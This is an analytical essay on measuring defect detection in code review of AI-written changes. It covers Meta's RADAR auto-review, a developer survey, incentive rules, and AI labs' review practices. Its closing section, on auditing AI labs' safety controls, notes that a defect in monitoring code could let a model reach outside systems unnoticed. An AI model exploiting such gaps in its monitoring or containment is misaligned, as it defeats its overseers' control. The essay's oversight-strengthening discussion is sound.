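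A company with limited time could start with escaped defects, because it already has most of the records, and plant a few dozen defects a year as a check. If the first method suggests that review catches 80% of defects and the second suggests 35%, the company probably isn't hearing about many of its failures. The planted defects may also have been unusually hard to find, which the company can test by giving them to a reviewer who knows the code well. Blind second review makes most sense for code where a single missed defect is very expensive. With any method, the company should calculate separate rates for different kinds of defect, and for agent-written and human-written changes, since one average could hide a kind of defect that reviewers never catch.

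There is little public evidence that companies measure what share of defects human reviewers find in AI-written code. Few organizations in LeadDev's survey track even escaped defects, the easiest of the four methods. Meta counts reversed changes and incidents, but calculating a detection rate also requires the number of defects that review caught. The methods are more common in research on the AI systems themselves. Song planted errors to compare AI reviewers, Yang and colleagues built their benchmark partly from escaped bugs, and *Fixed or Deleted?* planted defects to test coding agents. A company could test its own reviewers with the same kinds of faults.

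## Rewards and rules that keep the measures meaningful

Tying bonuses to the detection rate can spoil the measure, because it gives reviewers a reason to leave failures untraced. But if managers ignore the rate and keep rewarding speed, reviewers still have no time to read. The company therefore has to send reviewers few enough changes that they can read them carefully, and avoid punishing them for doing so.

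### How Meta routes changes by risk

Meta reduces the load with a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves low-risk changes so that people can concentrate on the rest. Meta built it because its reviewers couldn't keep up with the growing number of changes. Adams and colleagues describe these stages:

1. Eligibility. RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law, and anything that needs an additional review. Many of Meta's agents follow stored instructions, called *runbooks*, for standard jobs such as removing dead code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reversed or rejected them. Human authors need an eligible role and a place on an on-call rota.
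2. Risk score. A machine-learning model ranks the change by how likely it is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes pass. For agents the limit is the safest 20%, or 50% for runbooks with a strong record.
3. AI review. A language model sorts each edit into safe kinds, such as formatting or extra logging, and warning signs, such as a logic error or a security hole. It approves the change only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
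4. Validation. Automated tests and other fixed checks must give acceptable results.
5. Landing, which is Meta's word for merging. An agent's change merges after a delay in which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge at once and get a review afterward, or skip human review altogether if the change also passes a stricter check.

A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer. Each organization within Meta can adjust the limits. One organization effectively skips the risk score for agents' changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

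RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, merged 331,720 of them, and handled as many as 25,000 in a day. Adams and colleagues report that it cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck reads the figure as 3.3 times as fast, or about 70% less time.

### What a fiftieth of the incidents can mean

Changes reviewed by RADAR were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR also chooses which changes to review, and that choice could produce both ratios even if its AI reviewer approved everything. The ratios therefore don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do.

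In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. Suppose Meta makes 100,000 changes, of which 1,000 cause an incident. The score would flag 10,000 changes, including 600 of the 1,000 that cause incidents. Suppose also that RADAR takes 40,000 of the remaining changes, mostly simple edits, and that these cause only 13 incidents, a number invented for this example.

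| Changes | Number | Cause an incident | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky, sent to people | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |
| Not flagged, sent to people | 50,000 | 387 | 0.77% |
| Not flagged, sent to RADAR | 40,000 | 13 | 0.03% |

People review 60,000 changes with 987 incidents, a rate of 1.6%. RADAR's rate is one-fiftieth of that, even though its AI reviewer has done nothing.

The gap between Meta's two ratios also seems to come from selection. The risk score mainly predicts incidents, and a runbook must have had no incidents but may have had a few reversals. Choosing changes this way should reduce incidents much more than reversals, which is what happened.

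RADAR may still be a good idea. In the earlier example of one reviewer's choice, careful reading wasted the firm's time if fewer than one change in 15 had a defect. If RADAR's changes are as safe as they seem, Meta is right not to spend people's time on them, whatever the AI reviewer adds. Meta also had experts examine every incident, and they apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. But the AI reviewer's contribution will matter if Meta raises the limits and sends RADAR riskier changes.

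### A coin toss near the limit

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that their comparison doesn't establish cause. Meta could establish cause by randomly assigning changes near RADAR's risk cutoff. If RADAR accepts the safest 50% of changes, Meta could randomly divide eligible changes between the 45th and 55th risk percentiles into three groups. The first would merge after automated checks alone, the second would also get AI review, and the third would get human review instead.

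All three groups would have the same mix of changes, so selection couldn't explain a difference in their incident rates. The difference between the first two groups would show what the AI reviewer adds, and the difference between the last two would show how it compares with human reviewers. Meta would have to count every change in its original group, including those the AI reviewer rejected and someone then repaired, because dropping them would bring back the selection problem. If merging after automated checks alone seemed too risky, Meta could still run the other two groups.

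The main difficulty is that incidents are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

changes. For incident rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, that is about 47,000 per group. If a tenth of the 25,000 changes that RADAR can handle in a day fell near the limit, Meta could fill all three groups in about eight weeks. A company with 100 such changes a week would have to use reversals, which are more common. To distinguish reversal rates of 2% and 3% it would need about 3,800 changes per group, and two groups would take it nearly a year and a half. Either way, the result would apply only to changes near the limit.

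Meta already had an easier opportunity when it raised a limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, so that changes between those points that used to go to people became eligible for RADAR. Comparing incident rates for that band before and after would remove much of the selection bias, though other things may have changed at the same time. Adams and colleagues instead give a single ratio for all 535,000 changes, which can't show whether the riskier ones did worse.

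### What 2,590 developers found useful

RADAR reduces the number of changes that people read. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) examines what else helps. The researchers interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, evidently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. The survey ran in July and August 2026, and about 640 respondents answered questions about the strategies below. Each could name the two that helped most.

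| Strategy | Used it or saw it used | Named it among the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| Someone writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Changes must be ready before review starts | 41% | 15% |
| The tool blocks very large changes | 18% | 11% |
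| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Management measures and prioritizes code quality | 24% | 10% |
| Meetings or messages promote good review habits | 22% | 3% |

Respondents' two favorite fixes move work from the reviewer to the author. Appeals to good habits ranked last, although more than a fifth of respondents had seen them tried. One interviewee said of hurried authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". A meeting about norms doesn't change what those authors gain from merging quickly.

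Newman and colleagues also used the survey to test whether AI review helps people keep up. More than half of respondents said keeping up had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. None of the four measures of AI review, which covered how much people used it and how often they saw AI-written comments, was associated with less difficulty. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty.

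Yet 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Both results can be true, because the developers with the most to review have the strongest reason to try AI and may be struggling despite its help. In the studies of review comments, troubled files similarly made undiscussed changes look dangerous. AI could also speed up each review while the number of changes grows even faster.

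These are opinions from the roughly 9% of invited developers who responded. The survey didn't measure how many defects anyone found. Of those asked, 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

### Six rules and the evidence for them

Some companies make the problem worse by rewarding output alone. Newman and colleagues cite a study of a mid-sized company whose managers ordered developers to double their output with AI. The review load rose to match, and AI review largely replaced human review. The rules below are meant to prevent that, but most are based on inference.

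| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Measure detection for teams and processes, not for individual pay | Inferred from the multitask model and from airport screening data |
| Let someone other than the delivery manager hold the numbers | Inferred from Austin's study of measurement |
| Credit findings and reading time | Developers rate rewards for review as useful; the effect on detection is inferred |
| Make authors verify a change before asking for review | Developers' favorite strategy; the effect on detection is inferred |
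| Limit the number of open changes | Inferred from queueing arithmetic |
| Retire metrics that stop predicting escaped defects | Researchers have run this kind of check on comments; the benefit of the rule is inferred |

Detection rates are a poor basis for individual pay because reviewers would look for the kinds of defects the company plants and neglect others, as the multitask model predicts. A reviewer's score is also mostly luck until she has been tested on about a hundred planted defects. But a team score may motivate nobody, since each member can leave the careful reading to the others. The company can limit this by making one named person responsible for each review while still measuring detection rates by team.

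The manager who promised the release date shouldn't decide which failures count as escaped defects. An engineer in a separate quality or security group could plant the defects, trace the failures and publish team totals. Newman and colleagues recommend transparent productivity measures, and the group can explain its method openly while showing each reviewer's results only to that reviewer. The arrangement will probably fail when an executive planning layoffs asks for individual results, because if the group hands them over once, reviewers will assume it always does.

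A cash bonus for finding defects would have to be very large to motivate careful reading. In the earlier example, careful reading took 40 extra minutes and found an extra 0.05 defects per change on average. A reviewer who cared only about the bonus would read carefully only if the bonus for each defect were worth at least 800 minutes of her time (40/0.05). Two colleagues could earn that bonus in a few minutes if one planted a bug for the other to find. Recognition is safer, and Newman and colleagues suggest mentioning review work in performance evaluations.

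Crediting reviewers for their time is more direct because careful reading takes time. A company can set aside hours for review when it plans the week, so that reading no longer competes with the reviewer's own projects. Ten hours would allow 12 careful readings at 50 minutes each. If the team submits 40 changes, the manager can see that most will have to wait, get a skim, or go through automatic approval. The company should treat the hours as a budget, not a target, because review time is easy to fake.

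Requiring authors to verify their changes gives the work to the person who gets the credit and who should know best what the change is for. Incomplete descriptions are an old problem. Houck cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of their code. The requirement fails when the author's agent writes the description and reports that everything works. One engineering manager whom Newman and colleagues interviewed asks his team to run an AI review before submitting a change, then runs the same review himself to see whether they did. Asking the author to name a case she checked, such as a refund on day 30, is harder to satisfy with standard text.

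A limit on open changes shortens the wait for review. According to Little's law, the average wait in a steady queue equals the number of changes in it divided by the number that leave each week. If 120 changes are open and reviewers finish 40 a week, each change waits three weeks on average. A cap of 40 would cut that to one week without anyone reading faster. Authors would have to stop starting changes that nobody has time to review, and reviewers would feel less pressure to skim. RADAR applies a related limit by capping each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 changes a day. Authors can evade a cap by combining changes, so the size of each change needs a limit too. They can also approve each other's changes just to free up space.

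To decide when to retire a metric, a company can check every few months whether it still predicts escaped defects among changes of similar age and risk. Suppose 2% of changes with at least three comments used to have an escaped defect, compared with 4% of the others. If managers start rewarding comments and both figures become 3%, the comment count no longer predicts escaped defects. Krutauz and colleagues did a more elaborate version of this check when they reanalyzed review measures.

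This rule can fail in two ways. Escaped defects are rare, so a small team may have too few to see a pattern. A metric can also stop predicting failures because people use it well. If reviewers spend extra time on large changes, those changes may fail no more often than small ones. A manager who then stopped treating size as a warning sign would bring the failures back, so before retiring a metric, she should check whether anyone still acts on it.

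Most companies will keep rewarding output too, and some measures of it are less harmful than others. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, cites research on more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which autonomous agents raised commits, or saved edits, by 180% but releases by only 30%. Bhati proposes counting a change only after it has passed review, testing, security checks, deployment and operation in the live product. That would remove the reward for code that never ships, but a reviewer could still help raise the count by approving everything. Waiting 90 days to count changes and excluding any that had failed would make careless approval less attractive.

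### Whether review is the right place to learn

These rules treat review mainly as a way to find defects. Houck worries about losing its other benefits, such as training junior engineers. He supports automating routine checks and praises RADAR's careful selection of changes, but he wants the time saved to be used to make human review more valuable. He also argues that AI amplifies bad habits, so a company should first get used to small, well-explained changes and protected time for reviewers.

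Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, debated Houck on a panel and then replied in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026). She agrees that those benefits matter but asks why teams wait until the code is finished to pursue them. She argues that engineers who want to explore alternatives should do so before building one, and that juniors learn more from working beside an experienced colleague than from reading that colleague's finished solution. She adds that automated checks can enforce the design rules the team agrees on.

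Laycock would keep human review for exceptions, such as a major architectural change, code that crosses a security boundary, or a change the team feels unsure about. She thinks that having an AI agent imitate a human reviewer on everything else would only automate a ceremony. Houck also wants human attention to go to the changes that need judgment, so the two are closer on which changes people should review than their titles suggest. They differ on whether engineers come to understand a system by reading each other's changes or by designing and building it together.

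The survey by Newman and colleagues partly supports both sides. 62% of respondents agreed that review now feels less like an opportunity for mentoring, while 19% disagreed, which suggests that the benefit Houck describes is already shrinking. Respondents were split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase, as 43% agreed and 38% disagreed. One interviewee called review his main way of knowing what was happening in the product. But more respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss design with them less in advance, so teams are moving away from the early conversations that Laycock recommends.

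Pairing, Laycock's alternative, may also be getting less time-consuming. If an agent reduces a day's programming to an hour, a second engineer would spend only an hour pairing, about as long as a careful 50-minute reading. She would probably learn more by pairing, but she would no longer be an independent check, because two people who wrote the instructions together can easily share a mistaken belief about day 30. Pairing could therefore replace review as a way to learn, but tests or a separate reviewer would have to catch the defects the pair misses.

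### What AI laboratories say about their own review

Laboratories that sell coding agents face the same choice with their own code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company runs an AI reviewer on nearly every change. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, though this doesn't measure how many defects were found. The AI reviewer can't approve changes, so a person still decides whether to approve each one.

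The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says 80% of its production code is Claude-written* relays a figure closer to a detection rate. When Anthropic looked back at past outages of its Claude website, its AI reviewer reportedly caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Those bugs had already got past the checks in place at the time, so the figure estimates what a further check would add. The figure is secondhand, though, and doesn't include false alarms.

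Anthropic also applies a version of the rule that authors should verify first. It includes its secure-coding guidelines in its agents' instructions and updates them when an agent discovers a new class of bug. Agents also run a security review before submitting a change. This should help prevent known kinds of mistakes from recurring, but Anthropic's models both write and check the code, so they may share blind spots.

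Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* says that reviewing each line by hand "can't keep up once agents write most of the diff". But WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reports that the company's engineers still review generated changes and decide what merges. If they can't read every line, their approval depends partly on what the AI reviewer finds and what they choose to read. Planting defects in the code could test how well that combination works.

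Newman and colleagues name OpenAI among companies that have built software "factories" run by agents with little or no human involvement. Another, the security company StrongDM, tells its agents that humans must not review code. At the other extreme, guidelines from the Debian operating system project and the security organization OWASP require a person to review every change.

Bhati cites published figures showing that Google developers actively work on a change for about 60 minutes between sending it for review and submitting it. An AI system at Google that comments on coding practices has reached tens of thousands of developers. A company could report such measures of effort and reach without knowing how many defects its reviewers miss.

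### What an outside auditor could ask for

Outsiders will soon examine the safety controls of some of these companies. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that each company should have: controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee.

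In December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on dates: December 31 for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and January 31, 2027, for the controls' minimum standards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House said the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

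These commitments concern models and don't mention code review. But the controls are themselves software, and agents write much of the code at some of these companies. A defect in a monitoring program could let a model reach an outside system without anyone noticing. An auditor who has to judge whether the controls work therefore has good reason to ask how the company reviews changes to them, and could request:

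- a list of recent changes to the monitoring and containment code, with who or what wrote and approved each one
- the number of defects planted in such changes, the number reviewers found, and who chose the defects
- failures of the controls, traced back to the changes that caused them and grouped by the age of the change
- how often the only approver was the person who had directed the agent, or a model related to the one that wrote the code
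- what happened after reviewers refused to approve a change, and what their bonuses depend on

The auditor could also have an independent engineer re-review a random sample of approved changes. Defects should be planted only in a copy of the controls, because one that reached the real controls could switch off the monitoring it was meant to protect.

A company could decline all of these requests. The pledges are voluntary, the company hires its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The standards due on January 31 would be a good place to promise access to these records, since an auditor who has to negotiate for each one may get only the approval counts.
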